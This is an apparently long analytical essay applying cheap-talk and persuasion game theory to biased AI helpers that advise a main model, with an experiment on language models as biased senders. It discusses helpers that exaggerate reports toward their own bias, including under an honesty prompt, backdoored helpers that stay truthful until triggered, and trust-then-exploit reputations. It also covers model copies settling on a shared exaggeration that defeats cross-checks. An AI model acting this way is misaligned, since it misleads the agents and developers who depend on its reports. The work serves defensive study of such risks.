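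| 0.12 | 2 | 0.260 and 0.740 | 0.0352 | 58% | 0.0496 |

Even a bias of 1% of the range reduces a continuous scale to seven grades, and the top grade covers more than a quarter of the scale. The advice still removes 96% of the receiver's uncertainty, and it keeps most of its value at much larger biases.

The number of intervals is a poor measure of that value. At a bias of 0.04, a three-interval equilibrium gives the receiver a loss of 0.0135, and adding a fourth interval reduces it only to 0.0132. The extra interval covers 1% of the states, so the receiver seldom hears its message.

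### Who bears the cost of the bias

The receiver's action is the average of the states consistent with the message, so its errors above and below the truth cancel within each interval. With a bias of 0.12, the main model spends 13% in 26% of cases and 63% in the other 74%, which averages 50%, the same as the average need. The reviewer is biased toward 12 percentage points more spending on every update, but this bias does not raise average spending.

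A receiver that knows the bias and reasons correctly thus loses detail but is not pushed off target on average. Unlike the interval formula, this result does not depend on the uniform distribution or on the sender having found its best strategy. It does require that the receiver interpret the messages correctly and have squared losses. If too little testing were instead much worse than too much, the main model would deliberately do more testing than is needed on average.

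The sender's bias also increases its own expected loss. If the receiver's error is *e* = *a* − ω, the sender's loss is (*e* − *b*)², which expands to *e*² − 2*be* + *b*². The errors average zero, so the middle term does too, and the sender's expected loss is the receiver's expected loss plus *b*². At a bias of 0.12, that is 0.0352 + 0.0144 = 0.0496. The first term is the loss from vague messages, which the receiver shares, and the second arises because the receiver's action is not, on average, shifted upward as the sender wanted.

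Before learning the state, the sender would therefore prefer to be honest, if the receiver could rely on it. Full honesty would give the sender a loss of only *b*², or 0.0144. But once the sender knows the state, it has a reason to exaggerate, and the receiver knows this. Kazıklı, Sarıtaş and colleagues (2020), in *Signaling Games for Log-Concave Distributions*, note that the intervals disappear if the sender commits to a reporting rule in advance. Hasani Balyani and colleagues argue that language models cannot make this commitment, because they write their advice after seeing the input and cannot bind themselves to a policy that others can verify. This argument is not conclusive, since a helper with fixed weights does have a fixed reporting policy. But that policy only helps the main model if the main model or its developer knows what it is.

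Errors that average zero can still be large in a single decision. An update that needs 27% of the budget and one that needs 99% both get 63%. A developer with one important update could therefore end up 36 points off in either direction, even though the main model has interpreted the advice perfectly.

Much of the receiver's loss comes from the sender's inability to communicate credibly rather than from the size of the bias. If the main model let the reviewer set the budget directly, the reviewer would spend 12 points too much on every update. The resulting loss would be 0.0144, less than half the 0.0352 that the main model loses when it listens to advice and decides for itself. With a bias of 0.01, the main model's loss is 33 times as large when it decides for itself as when it hands over the decision. *Mediation, arbitration and negotiation* (Goltsman, Hörner and colleagues, 2009) proves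 that the best binding rule for the receiver is to let the sender choose any action up to a cap of 1 − *b*. At a bias of 0.12, the reviewer could spend up to 88% of the budget, and the receiver's loss would fall to about 0.0121.

This is a reason to delegate to a helper whose bias is small and known, but not to one that an attacker might have altered, because the receiver's loss under full delegation is *b*², however large *b* turns out to be. The receiver must also stick to the rule after hearing the sender's choice, even though it would then prefer to subtract the bias. A harness could enforce such a cap on a main model.

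### Reaching an equilibrium

Blume, Lai and Lim point out that the equilibrium approach does not explain how the players reach an equilibrium. The players might do so by repeatedly adjusting to each other.

Suppose the reviewer again has a bias of 0.12, and the main model initially interprets "low" as the bottom half of the range and "high" as the top half, so it spends 25% or 75%. The reviewer prefers the high action whenever its target is above 50%, so it says "high" for any update that needs more than 38%. The main model then spends 56% on average, 6 points more than the updates need. When the main model adjusts to how the reviewer uses the two words, its actions become 19% and 69%, and the reviewer moves the boundary to 32%. After another round of adjustment, the boundary is 29%. Each round halves the distance from the equilibrium boundary of 26%, and the average overspending disappears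 whenever the main model's actions match the reviewer's current boundary.

Kazıklı and colleagues prove that such alternating adjustments converge for a family of distributions that includes the normal distribution. But both sides have to adjust, and in the Advisor Models training loop only the adviser did. If the adviser's reward had contained a bias, the loop would have resembled the first half of each round above, in which the sender exploits the receiver's current habits, without the second half, in which the receiver corrects them.

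### Choosing among several equilibria

At a bias of 0.04 there are four equilibria, with one, two, three and four intervals. The figures in the table apply if the two sides end up in the most informative equilibrium. Crawford and Sobel favored it because both sides have a lower expected loss there before the sender learns the state.

Chen and colleagues do not find that reason compelling, because a sender that already knows the state may prefer a less informative equilibrium. With a bias of 0.12, a reviewer whose update needs 38% does best when the main model spends 50%. The main model spends exactly that in the babbling equilibrium, where it ignores the reviewer, but spends 63% in the two-interval equilibrium.

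Chen and colleagues propose a different test. An equilibrium passes if a sender in the lowest state would gain nothing by proving that it is in that state. In the example, the lowest state is an update that needs no testing, for which the reviewer's target is 12%. Under babbling, the main model spends 50%, which misses the target by 38 points. If the reviewer could prove the truth, the main model would spend nothing and miss by only 12 points, so babbling fails the test. In the two-interval equilibrium, the main model spends 13%, one point from the target, so that equilibrium passes. In the uniform-quadratic game, they show that only the equilibrium with the most intervals passes. They also derive the test from small departures from the game, such as a slight penalty for lying, combined with the requirement that higher states lead to higher messages and actions.

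This makes the most informative equilibrium a reasonable benchmark, but two language models might not reach it. Blume, Lai and Lim observe that players with conflicting interests have no obvious way to decide how to use their words. The percentages in the table are therefore best read as upper limits for this game. A main model that has learned to ignore its helper entirely may also be in equilibrium, and it gains nothing from the advice.

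### How far the limits extend

The cutoff at 1/4 depends partly on the state having a lowest and a highest value. For distributions such as the normal, which have neither, Kazıklı and colleagues prove that equilibria with any number of intervals exist at any bias.

The model also assumes that every message arrives exactly as the sender wrote it. Blume, Board and Kawamura show that a small amount of random error can help both sides. In their example with a bias of 0.10, one message in 126 is replaced by a random one. A receiver that gets a low message allows for the chance that it is an error, so it chooses a slightly higher action. This is closer to what the sender wants in low states, so the sender becomes willing to describe those states in more detail. This produces an equilibrium with three intervals instead of two, and the receiver's loss falls from 0.0308 to 0.0300 even after counting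 the errors. Noise also makes some communication possible when the bias is between 1/4 and 1/2. Above 1/2, Goltsman and colleagues show that communication is useless even with a neutral mediator or a binding arbitrator.

The state in the game is also a single number. Wolitzky gives an example with two numbers, in which a seller has two goods, the buyer will buy at most one, and the seller cares only about making a sale. The buyer would learn nothing from praise for both goods, because the seller would offer it regardless of their quality. But the seller can credibly say which good is better, since it earns the same from either. This raises the chance of a sale from 1/2 to 2/3 and also benefits the buyer. A helper that is always biased toward installing some library might likewise give the main model honest advice about which one to install. Wolitzky questions how robust the result in the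 example is, because even a slight preference between the goods could determine what the seller says.

### Assumptions a pipeline may break

Five assumptions matter most for applying these results to helpers and main models.

- The receiver knows the bias. It needs *b* to work out where the sender's boundaries lie, and so what each message means. A main model usually reads a helper's text without any account of what the helper's training rewarded.
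- The receiver reasons correctly. It averages over every state in which the sender would have sent the message, whereas a *credulous receiver* takes the message at face value.
- The sender sends one message. Goltsman and colleagues show that this is a real restriction, because several rounds of talk can convey more, and a coding agent may consult the same helper many times in a session.
- There is only one sender. A main model with several helpers can compare their reports, although some of those helpers may have read only what another one wrote.
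- The receiver cannot verify anything. A main model often can, by opening a file or running a test.

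## Hidden motives, trusting listeners and chains of advisers

Economists have since relaxed several assumptions in Crawford and Sobel's game. They found that a receiver can lose less by believing a slightly biased adviser than by correctly allowing for its motives, and that a second adviser can provide no benefit.

### Taking a biased adviser at its word

Suppose again that a reviewer with a bias *b* of 0.12 advises a main model on how much of a testing budget to spend. If the main model is a credulous receiver, the reviewer doesn't need to be vague. It reports the figure it wants, and the main model spends that amount. An update that needs 30% of the budget gets 42%. Every action is too high by *b*, so the main model's loss is *b*², or 0.0144.

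*Naive audience and communication bias* (Ottaviani and Squintani, 2006) studies a version in which reports and actions are capped at the top of the range. An update that needs 95% of the budget then gets 100% instead of 107%, and the average loss falls slightly, to *b*² − 2*b*³/3, or 0.0132.

Both figures are well below 0.0352, the equilibrium loss of a receiver that knows the bias and interprets every message correctly. Ottaviani and Squintani call such a receiver sophisticated. But a sophisticated receiver cannot just decide to be credulous, because once it had a precise report, it would do better to subtract the bias.

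Credulity has the largest relative advantage when the bias is small. In the most informative equilibrium, the sophisticated receiver's loss is roughly *b*/3, so it halves when the bias halves, while the credulous receiver's loss falls to a quarter.

The comparison reverses at larger biases. A receiver that ignores all advice and chooses 0.5 loses 1/12, which is less than *b*² once *b* exceeds about 0.29. If actions cannot leave the range, the threshold is about 0.33. Ottaviani and Squintani's result in favor of credulity therefore needs an upper limit on the bias, which they do not state.

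Average squared loss also doesn't show the direction of the errors, which matters for security. Over 100 updates, the credulous main model would use about 11 full testing budgets more than needed, because nearly all its errors are upward. The sophisticated main model makes larger individual errors, but they tend to cancel, so its total would typically be off by about two budgets in either direction. An attacker or vendor that wants to push decisions one way gets almost everything it wants from a credulous main model.

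The case for credulity also depends on the bias really being small. Suppose a helper has a bias of 0.01, but there is a 1% chance that an attacker controls it and makes it report 100% every time. If that happens, a credulous main model loses 1/3 on average. The chance of compromise adds 0.0033 to its expected loss, more than 30 times the loss from the ordinary bias.

### Credulous and sophisticated receivers together

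A vendor's helper may advise many main models, some more trusting than others. *Credulity, lies, and costly talk* (Kartik, Ottaviani and Squintani, 2007) analyzes a sender that addresses a mixed audience and cares about the average response. The quantity the sender reports on has no upper limit, so hours of testing are a better example than shares of a budget.

Suppose the reviewer's goal is two more hours of testing than each update needs, and half of the main models are credulous. In equilibrium, the reviewer adds four hours to every report. The sophisticated main models subtract four and do the right amount of testing, while the credulous ones do four hours too much. The average excess is two hours, which matches the reviewer's goal, so exaggerating further would not serve that goal. Credulous receivers therefore stop the escalating exaggeration and correction that rules out precise advice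 in the original game.

In general, if a share α of the audience is credulous, the exaggeration is *b*/α, so each credulous receiver's loss grows as their share shrinks. If all the main models in the example were credulous, each one's loss would be 2² = 4. If half were, the loss would be 4² = 16 for each credulous model and zero for the others.

When the scale does have a top, precise exaggeration only works below a certain point. In the testing-budget example with a bias of 0.12, suppose the reviewer advises one main model that has a 50% chance of being credulous. Under Ottaviani and Squintani's formulas, the reviewer adds 24 points to its report for any update that needs less than 71.2% of the budget, and reports 100% for any update that needs more. A sophisticated main model subtracts 24 points from the lower reports. When it reads "100%", it spends 85.6% of the budget, the midpoint of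 the range from 71.2% to 100% which that report covers.

| Chance that the receiver is credulous | Credulous receiver's loss | Sophisticated receiver's loss |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 0.0352 |
| 1/2 | 0.0490 | 0.0020 |
| 1 | 0.0132 | – |

The sender's uncertainty about which kind of receiver it faces helps sophisticated receivers and hurts credulous ones. Ottaviani and Squintani conclude that teaching people to distrust biased advice can reduce the information everyone gets. They prefer measures that reduce the bias itself, such as cutting the ties between experts and the interest groups that sponsor them.

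That conclusion assumes a sender that adapts to its audience, but a helper with fixed weights adapts only when someone retrains it. If its training rewarded it for influencing main models that took its reports at face value, it would report the state plus *b*. A main model that learned to subtract *b* would then recover the true state until the helper was retrained.

When credulity is rare enough, the original interval equilibria also survive, but only if a sophisticated receiver treats an unexpectedly low message as a sign that the state is high. Ottaviani and Squintani consider this somewhat implausible. They find that their equilibrium fits experiments with human subjects better than the original theory does. Senders in those experiments exaggerated and conveyed more information than the original theory predicts. In one experiment, senders with a large bias chose the highest available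 message 57% of the time.

A penalty for lying can have the same effect as credulous receivers. Kartik and colleagues subtract *k*(*m* − ω)² from the sender's payoff, where *m* is the report and ω the truth. The exaggeration starts at zero in the lowest state and rises toward *b*/*k*. With a bias *b* of two hours and *k* = 2, the exaggeration stays below one hour, and a receiver that knows both numbers can work out the truth exactly. Training a helper to avoid false statements might act like such a penalty. But a moderate penalty would still leave exaggerated reports, and a credulous main model would act on them.

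Credulous customers also change the vendor's incentives. In the original game, the bias hurts the sender too, so a firm would gain by removing its own conflict of interest. Kartik and colleagues point out that a firm with credulous customers can profit from deceiving them, so it may not remove the conflict voluntarily. They offer this as a possible reason for regulators to make banks separate their research from their investment business.

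### Advisers whose motives are unknown

So far we have assumed that the sophisticated receiver knows *b*, but a developer who installs a helper may have only a rough idea of how likely it is to be trustworthy. *An Analysis of Stock Recommendations* (Morgan and Stocken, 2003) studies investors who do not know whether an analyst shares their interests, and finds that any such uncertainty makes full revelation impossible. Under certain conditions, an honest analyst can still credibly convey bad news about a stock, but never good news.

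A simplified example shows why. A helper tells the main model whether a library is safe, and half of all libraries are. There is a 90% chance that the helper is aligned and always truthful, and a 10% chance that it is biased toward installing things and always answers "safe". Only an aligned helper ever answers "unsafe", so the main model can be certain when it gets that answer. After "safe", the probability that the library really is safe is:

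0.5/(0.5 + 0.5 × 0.1) ≈ 0.91

An aligned helper cannot make its good news more convincing, because a biased helper would use the same words. On a finer scale, Ottaviani and Squintani describe Morgan and Stocken's equilibrium as one where the sender reveals low states exactly and gives only a range for high ones. Morgan and Stocken connect this to the broad categories that brokerages use to rate stocks.

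The main model could instead learn about the helper from the helper's record. *A Theory of Credibility* (Sobel, 1985) models an adviser that becomes credible by repeatedly providing accurate and valuable information. This can support a long relationship without a binding contract. But an adviser with hostile motives can also gain from building a reputation, and Sobel works out when it would benefit from exploiting that reputation. Bils, Judd and Smith (2024) summarize the usual pattern in this literature as a period of building trust followed by exploitation, which destroys the trust.

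Bayes' rule gives the value of a good record. Suppose the main model initially puts a probability of 0.9 on the helper being honest, and an honest helper always tells the truth. If a hostile helper would have told the truth half the time, one report that turns out to be true raises this trust to:

0.9/(0.9 + 0.1 × 0.5) ≈ 0.947

Ten such reports would raise trust to 0.9999. This result depends heavily on how often a hostile helper would have lied. If it would have lied only once in a hundred reports, ten true reports raise trust from 0.9 to 0.909. If it would always have told the truth about such matters, the ten reports leave trust at 0.9.

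An adviser's honesty when little is at stake is therefore weak evidence that it can be trusted. A hostile adviser would also tell the truth about trivial things, because misleading the receiver about them gains it almost nothing and risks its influence over an important decision later. In the library example, correctly calling a library safe is no evidence of honesty either, because the biased helper would have said the same. Only answers about unsafe libraries distinguish a biased helper from an honest one.

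Developers might respond by giving a new helper small tasks and increasing its responsibility gradually. In *Starting small to communicate*, Atakan, Koçkesen and Kubilay (2020) find that stakes grow over time in a repeated cheap-talk game when the potential conflict is large, although in their game the receiver, not the sender, privately knows about the conflict. Starting small limits early losses, but it reveals a hostile helper only if that helper would misbehave on small tasks.

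These models describe advisers that plan ahead, which a helper with no memory between sessions may be unable to do. A backdoor can produce the same record without any planning. A backdoored helper is truthful until its trigger appears, so a thousand accurate reports without the trigger don't change the probability that it has a backdoor.

A misaligned helper with a constant bias is much easier to find. If an honest helper's estimates have random errors of about 0.2, and a biased helper adds 0.12 to every estimate, then checking eleven reports is enough to put the biased helper's average error about two standard errors above zero.

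A single false report is ambiguous because honest helpers also make mistakes. Suppose honest helpers are wrong 2% of the time and hostile ones half the time. One false report then lowers the probability that a helper is honest from 0.9 to about 0.26. If that probability started at 0.99, a developer who removed every helper after one error would mostly remove honest ones.

### A reporting policy fixed in advance

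In cheap talk, the sender decides what to say after learning the facts. Kamenica and Gentzkow (2011), in *Bayesian Persuasion*, study a sender who must choose a reporting policy before learning the facts, and a receiver who knows that policy. Their main example is a prosecutor who wants as many convictions as possible. The judge considers convicting an innocent person and acquitting a guilty one equally bad, so she convicts if the probability of guilt is at least one half.

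Of every 100 defendants, 30 are guilty. With no further evidence the judge acquits everyone. If the prosecutor runs an investigation that always reveals the truth, she convicts 30. The prosecutor does best with a less accurate investigation, whose results he must report in full:

- For the 30 guilty defendants, it always points to guilt.
- For the 70 innocent ones, it points to guilt in 30 cases (3/7) and to innocence in 40 (4/7).

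The judge sees evidence of guilt in 60 of the 100 cases. Because she knows how the prosecutor designed the investigation, she knows that half of these 60 defendants are innocent. Those even odds leave her indifferent between convicting and acquitting, and Kamenica and Gentzkow assume that she then does what the prosecutor prefers. She convicts all 60, even though she knows that only 30 of the 100 defendants are guilty.

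Nobody has deceived the judge. Her verdicts are right in 70 cases out of 100, the same as if she had acquitted everyone. The evidence therefore changed 60 verdicts without improving her accuracy. If she required a 0.9 probability of guilt to convict, the prosecutor could get at most 33 convictions, because the 30 guilty defendants would have to make up at least nine-tenths of those convicted. A main model that demands stronger evidence before an irreversible step reduces a persuader's influence in the same way.

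Without the commitment, the prosecutor would get no convictions. He would prefer to report guilt even when an investigation pointed to innocence, and the judge would expect this and ignore him.

Whether commitment also helps the receiver depends on the decision. In the testing-budget game, a sender that could commit would choose complete honesty, which also suits the receiver. The prosecutor gains by blurring the evidence because the judge has only two options. Kamenica and Gentzkow show that a sender can benefit from persuasion whenever it has information it would want to share and small changes in belief would not alter the receiver's default action. Many pipeline decisions, such as whether to merge a change or run a command, are of this kind.

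### Frozen weights as a form of commitment

Like the prosecutor, a helper with frozen weights cannot adopt a new reporting policy after seeing a particular case. But the receiver also has to know the policy. In Kamenica and Gentzkow's real-world examples, the receiver knows it through law or public procedure. Medical researchers must register a trial before enrolling anyone, and schools may commit to a coarse grading policy. The receiver cannot learn a helper's policy just from knowing that its weights are frozen. An MIT OpenCourseWare lecture recasts the prosecutor as a project manager who recommends every strong project and 43% of the weak ones. The lecturer then asks how the manager gains a reputation for credibility and whether she can lose it.

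A developer could learn a helper's policy by testing it. Suppose a helper reviews updates of which 30% are safe to merge, and it follows the prosecutor's policy. If the developer gives it 100 updates known to be unsafe, it will approve about 43 of them, give or take five. The main model can then give each approved update a 50% chance of being safe. If the main model instead used an approval rate of 10% for unsafe updates, it would estimate this chance at 81%, and half the updates it merged would be unsafe.

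The test is useful only if the helper behaves the same way afterward. A vendor may replace the model under the same name, an injected instruction may override its usual policy, and a backdoor may never appear in the test. A main model can allow for some of this. Suppose a perfectly honest review reaches it in a fraction *q* of cases, and an attacker substitutes an approval in the rest. In the same example, an approved update is then safe with probability 0.3/(0.3 + 0.7(1 − *q*)), which is 0.68 if *q* is 0.8. The probability falls below one half when *q* is below 4/7, so a main model with the judge's standard should then ignore the helper, even if it is honest most of the time.

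A frozen helper is therefore closest to Kamenica and Gentzkow's case when the developer has tested the same version on similar inputs and told the main model the results. An untested helper is closer to cheap talk with unknown motives, even though its weights are fixed. An attacker who chooses a helper's training has an advantage over a helper that only chooses its words, because the attacker can pick the whole policy in advance with the main model's decision rule in mind.

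Kamenica and Gentzkow also prove that a sender who can commit gains at least as much as in any other communication game with the same preferences and starting beliefs. The 60% conviction rate is thus an upper limit when the judge reasons correctly and knows how the prosecutor behaves, whereas a credulous judge would convict everyone the prosecutor accused.

Experiments suggest that people do not behave quite as theories of cheap talk and Bayesian persuasion predict. Frechette (2017) presented an experiment that treats the two as extremes of one framework, with no commitment in cheap talk and full commitment in Bayesian persuasion. Participants conveyed more information than the theory predicts when messages were verifiable, and less when they were not.

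### Asking a second adviser

A natural defense against one biased helper is to consult another. In *A model of expertise*, Krishna and Morgan (2001) study a decision maker who consults two experts in sequence. Both experts know the same facts, so the second can help only by making the first more honest. Consulting both is never better than consulting one if they are biased in the same direction, but it is always better if their biases are opposed. In that case, an extended debate with a chance of rebuttal can lead the experts to reveal everything they know.

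When helpers share the same bias, it matters whether they report at the same time or one after the other. Suppose two reviewers are both biased toward spending 12 percentage points more of the budget on testing than an update needs, and the main model acts on the lower of their two reports. If an update needs 30% and the reviewers report at the same time, neither can raise the spending by reporting 42% when the other reports 30%, so truth-telling by both is stable. But if the second reviewer sees that the first reported 42%, it has no incentive to report less, because its bias also favors 42%. Keeping the two reports separate can therefore help.

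Two copies of one model could defeat this precaution without communicating. Both follow the same policy, so if one reports an exaggerated 42%, the other probably will too, and the lower of the two reports is still 42%. Neither copy would gain by changing its answer, so this shared exaggeration is stable under the same rule that makes truth-telling stable. Identical training makes it easy for the copies to settle on the same exaggeration.

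If the second helper is instead biased 12 points downward, then in the simplest case the two helpers report 42% and 18%, which average to the correct 30%. The main model does not need to know how large the biases are, provided they are equal. Averaging fails if one helper exaggerates more than the other, and Krishna and Morgan's equilibria do not rely on averaging. Their result still suggests choosing a second helper for its different incentives. For example, one reviewer could have been rewarded in training for finding faults and the other for saving time.

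The main model has another way to get honest answers when a decision involves several quantities. Lai, Lim and Wang describe Battaglini's 2002 result that, with two senders and an unlimited range of states in several dimensions, full revelation is possible however biased the senders are. Suppose the main model must choose both the amount of testing and the speed of a release. One helper wants too much testing but shares the user's view on speed, and the other wants too fast a release but shares the user's view on testing. The main model can ask the first helper only about speed and the second only about testing. As long as each answer affects only the matter asked about, neither helper gains by lying, however large its bias on the other matter.

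The method also fails when the helpers are copies of each other. Two copies of the helper biased toward too much testing would both be reliable about speed and unreliable about testing. The method needs helpers whose biases point in different directions, so that each can give reliable information where the other can't.

People find it hard to reach these equilibria even when they exist. *Communication with Multiple Senders*, a laboratory study by Vespa and Wilson, found full revelation in particular settings, but usually only part of the information was transmitted. Senders exaggerated roughly as the theory predicts, while receivers used various rules of thumb.

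Dividing information among helpers can make their advice less informative. *Decentralized Advice*, by Feddersen and Gradwohl, compares one sender who knows everything with several senders who each hold a distinct but related piece. In its model, the divided senders convey nothing to a single receiver, although they can be fully informative when there are several receivers. An orchestrator that gives each subagent a different part of a codebase creates a similar division. This does no harm of this kind if the subagents share the user's goals, but if they share a bias, the orchestrator cannot assume that many partial reports will be more trustworthy than one complete report.

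Copies are a weaker check on honest mistakes too. If three independent reviewers are each wrong 10% of the time, a majority vote is wrong only 2.8% of the time. If the reviewers always make the same mistakes, the vote is still wrong 10% of the time. Starting from even odds, a main model that treated these reviewers as independent would be 99.9% confident in three matching verdicts that justify only 90%. Real copies fall in between, since random sampling makes their answers vary. Two different models can also share mistakes if both rely on the same misleading page.

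### Advice that passes through several helpers

Helpers can also form a chain, as when a reviewer writes to a summarizer and only the summary reaches the main model. Ambrus, Azevedo and Kamada analyzed such chains in *Hierarchical Cheap Talk* (2013) and found that if nobody randomizes, intermediaries cannot improve on direct communication and their order makes no difference.

An intermediary with a large bias can still do little harm. For example, a reviewer with a bias of 0.04 can convey four intervals in direct communication, and the main model's loss is 0.0132. If a summarizer with a bias of 0.12 is placed between them, it receives only the interval the reviewer reported, so it must choose between a few widely spaced actions. It will pass on the report faithfully if the next action up is at least 0.24 higher, twice its bias, because with a smaller gap it would prefer to move the main model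 up a step.

With four intervals, the two lowest actions are only 0.09 apart, so that equilibrium does not hold. With three intervals, the actions are 0.087, 0.34 and 0.753, which are far enough apart for the equilibrium to hold. The main model's loss rises only from 0.0132 to 0.0135, although the summarizer's bias is three times the reviewer's. A summarizer with a bias of 0.15 would leave two intervals and a loss of 0.0224. With a bias above 0.25, no information would get through, even though the reviewer is nearly aligned with the user.

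Intermediaries can help if they randomize. Ivanov showed in *Communication via a Strategic Mediator* (2010) that a suitably biased intermediary can do as much for the receiver as the best neutral mediator. The randomizing helps in much the same way as the random errors in the example from Blume, Board and Kawamura. The possible gain is tiny when the adviser's bias *b* is small. With the best neutral mediator, the receiver's loss is *b*(1 − *b*)/3. At a bias of 0.12 this is 0.0352, the same to four decimal places as with direct communication. At a bias of 0.20 it is 0.0533, compared with 0.0608 for direct communication. Such gains would hardly justify the effort of finding an intermediary with exactly the right bias.

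All of these results assume that everyone in the chain interprets messages correctly. If every helper takes the previous report at face value and adds its own bias, the biases accumulate. Three helpers that each add 0.05 shift the final action by 0.15, and the loss is nine times what a single helper would cause. Six helpers shift it by 0.30, and the main model would then do better to ignore the advice if its actions are unrestricted.

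## How language models behave as biased advisers

The theory does not establish what a language model does when its goal differs from the receiver's. It might give only a broad range, as the sender does in Crawford and Sobel's equilibrium, or an exact figure shifted in the direction it prefers. Hasani Balyani and colleagues tested this with eight language models as senders in the uniform-quadratic game.

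### The experiment

Four of the models (GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and Llama 3.3 70B) answer directly. The other four (GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 5, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Kimi-K3) are reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering. Each prompt gave the model the state to six decimal places, the bias and the sender's goal, and asked for one short message without an explanation. The experiment used the same 200 random states at five levels of bias from 0 to 0.12, and logged 39,569 calls.

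They also varied the instructions. A neutral prompt only described the game, another told the model to maximize its own payoff, and a third said that "accurate and honest communication is important". Two others gave hints about the equilibrium.

The researchers simulated the receiver with a statistical rule, or decoder, instead of a second model. The decoder estimated the state from each message, and the researchers fitted it using other messages that the same model had written with the same bias and prompt. It therefore had data on how the sender exaggerated.

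To measure how informative the messages were, the researchers divided the range of states into 20 equal bins and calculated the *normalized mutual information*, the share of the uncertainty about the correct bin that the message removes. The score ranges from 0, when the message reveals nothing, to 1 for full disclosure. A message that revealed only whether the state was in the upper or lower half would score log 2 / log 20, or about 0.23.

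### Exact figures with the bias added

The table shows the average scores with the neutral, payoff and honesty prompts.

| Bias *b* | Language models | Most informative equilibrium |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.996 | 1.000 |
| 0.01 | 0.960 | 0.529 |
| 0.04 | 0.907 | 0.327 |
| 0.08 | 0.852 | 0.221 |
| 0.12 | 0.815 | 0.183 |

These averages exclude Llama because about one in six of its messages broke the format rules, more than the limit the researchers had set in advance allowed.

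The messages became less informative as the bias grew, as the theory predicts, but they always conveyed far more information than the equilibrium allows. At a bias of 0.12, the models scored 4.5 times as high as the equilibrium level.

Nearly all the messages were bare numbers, usually the state plus the bias. At a bias of 0.01, 99.5% of the reports were within 0.002 of that sum. A reviewer that followed this rule with a bias of 0.12 would report that a library update needs 42% of the testing budget when it needs 30%.

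The 4.5-fold gap overstates the practical difference, because the score rises a lot with fine detail that barely affects squared loss. At this bias, the equilibrium already removes 58% of the receiver's squared error. The median sender's loss in the experiment was 0.0163, which is 0.0019 more than *b*². If the receiver's errors average zero, the extra 0.0019 is the receiver's own loss, so the models' messages removed about 98% of its squared error.

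### Informative reports can still mislead

These reports are truthful only in a loose sense, despite the title of Hasani Balyani and colleagues' paper, *Truthful AI Advisors*. A receiver that knows the bias can subtract it, while one that takes the report at face value takes exactly the action the sender's bias favors. The information score is the same in both cases because it measures what a well-informed receiver could learn from the message, not what a particular main model would do with it.

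The main model can do well with only a rough idea of the helper's bias. Suppose it is told only that the bias is one of the five in the experiment, each equally likely. If it subtracts the average bias, 0.05, from every report, its expected loss is 0.0020, compared with 0.0045 if it uses the reports without adjustment. In the most informative equilibria, where the bias is known, the average loss over the same five biases is 0.0156. This calculation depends on every possible bias being small, which a developer cannot assume if an attacker might control the helper.

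It is also unclear whether the models were lying. A message containing only "0.42" could be a claim about the state or a request for an action, and the prompts did not specify which to send. In a pipeline, the helper's wording would usually make this clear. The main model might be able to check a false statement such as "The update needs 42% of the budget", but it would have to ask for the reasons behind a recommendation such as "Spend 42% of the budget".

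### Instructions and hints

The messages were about equally informative whether the prompt told the model to maximize its payoff or to be honest. The honesty prompt also did not stop the exaggeration at the lowest positive bias. It produced about a third of the reports at that bias, so if 99.5% of all those reports included the bias, at least 98% of the reports from the honesty prompt must have done so. Adding a sentence about honesty to a helper's instructions may therefore achieve little if the helper's objective conflicts with honesty. This result is uncertain, however, because the honesty prompt still stated the biased payoff formula, which a model could have read as a description of what to recommend.

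The researchers also tested whether the models could produce the equilibrium with help, by telling each one how many intervals the most informative equilibrium has at its level of bias. Gemini 3.5 Flash then stated a correct interval in 84% to 99% of its messages, depending on the bias, and GPT-5.5 did so in 65% to 80%. Claude Sonnet 5 and Kimi-K3 did so in 20% to 64%. The four models without extended reasoning almost never did.

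These models may have known the formula from their training data, since it is standard in economics. To check whether they were doing the calculation, the researchers gave them a false hint that specified two more intervals than any equilibrium allows. Gemini 3.5 Flash ignored it and stated an interval from the true equilibrium in 9% to 35% of its messages, while no other model did so in more than 2%. GPT-5.5 usually used the false number and sent labels such as "Interval 9", so its success with the correct hint is weaker evidence that it understood the game.

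The correct hint made the sender worse off in 29 of the 32 combinations of model and bias. The simulated receiver could already correct for exaggeration, so the sender's loss at a bias of 0.12 was 0.0144 with precise reports, compared with 0.0496 with the equilibrium intervals. The models' failure to use intervals without a hint is not evidence of restraint, because vagueness would not have helped the sender. Hasani Balyani and colleagues acknowledge that their results do not show what the models would do in a setting where vagueness helped.

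### An error in the original analysis

The researchers' first analysis gave the opposite result for the reasoning models. Their decoder took the first number in each message and treated it as a point on a single scale. This worked for bare numbers, but the hints changed the format of the messages. "Interval 7" became 7, and "The state is in [0.51, 0.74]" became 0.51.

At a bias of 0.01, GPT-5.5 stated the exact seven-interval equilibrium in 80% of its messages, but the analysis found only two intervals and gave an information score of 0.17. Correcting the decoder to handle each type of message separately raised the score to 0.54, close to the equilibrium value of 0.53. The researchers also added a simpler check that requires no statistical fitting. It searches the text for a stated interval and compares it with the theoretical one.

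The finding that models add their bias to the state does not depend on this correction, because the messages that showed this bias were bare numbers. But another decoder wrongly scored these precise reports as almost uninformative. It used only embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent a text's meaning. Developers who audit a helper's advice automatically could make similar mistakes, especially if the helper changes its format partway through a session.

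### Human senders

People also reveal more than the equilibrium allows, although much less consistently. In *Overcommunication and Bounded Rationality in Strategic Information Transmission Games* (Cai and Wang, 2003; published in *Games and Economic Behavior* in 2006), students, mostly undergraduates, played a simplified version of the game for money. The state was 1, 3, 5, 7 or 9, and the receiver chose a whole number from 1 to 9. The sender wanted that number to exceed the state by 0.5, 1.2, 2 or 4. No two students played each other more than once.

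When the sender wanted an action 4 points too high, the theory predicts that messages convey nothing. But the correlation between state and message was 0.39, and the correlation between message and action was 0.54, so receivers trusted the messages more than they should have in equilibrium. When the sender wanted an action 2 points too high, the correlation between state and message was 0.73, above the predicted 0.50, but the correlation between state and action was 0.62, below the predicted 0.71. Cai and Wang attribute the weaker link between state and action to mismatches, since a receiver might believe a sender who exaggerated or discount one who told the truth.

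Thirty-two students played 31 rounds with the 4-point difference, enough to classify most of them by strategy. As senders, two told the truth and eight added their bias to the state, as the language models did. Ten always sent the highest message, and four responded almost optimally to receivers' actual behavior. The other eight followed no consistent pattern. The researchers found no clear sign of learning over the 31 rounds.

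This mix of strategies makes messages hard to interpret, because a "9" could come from a truthful sender in state 9 or an exaggerating one in state 5. The language models mostly followed the same rule, so a receiver that knew the bias could apply the same correction to their reports.

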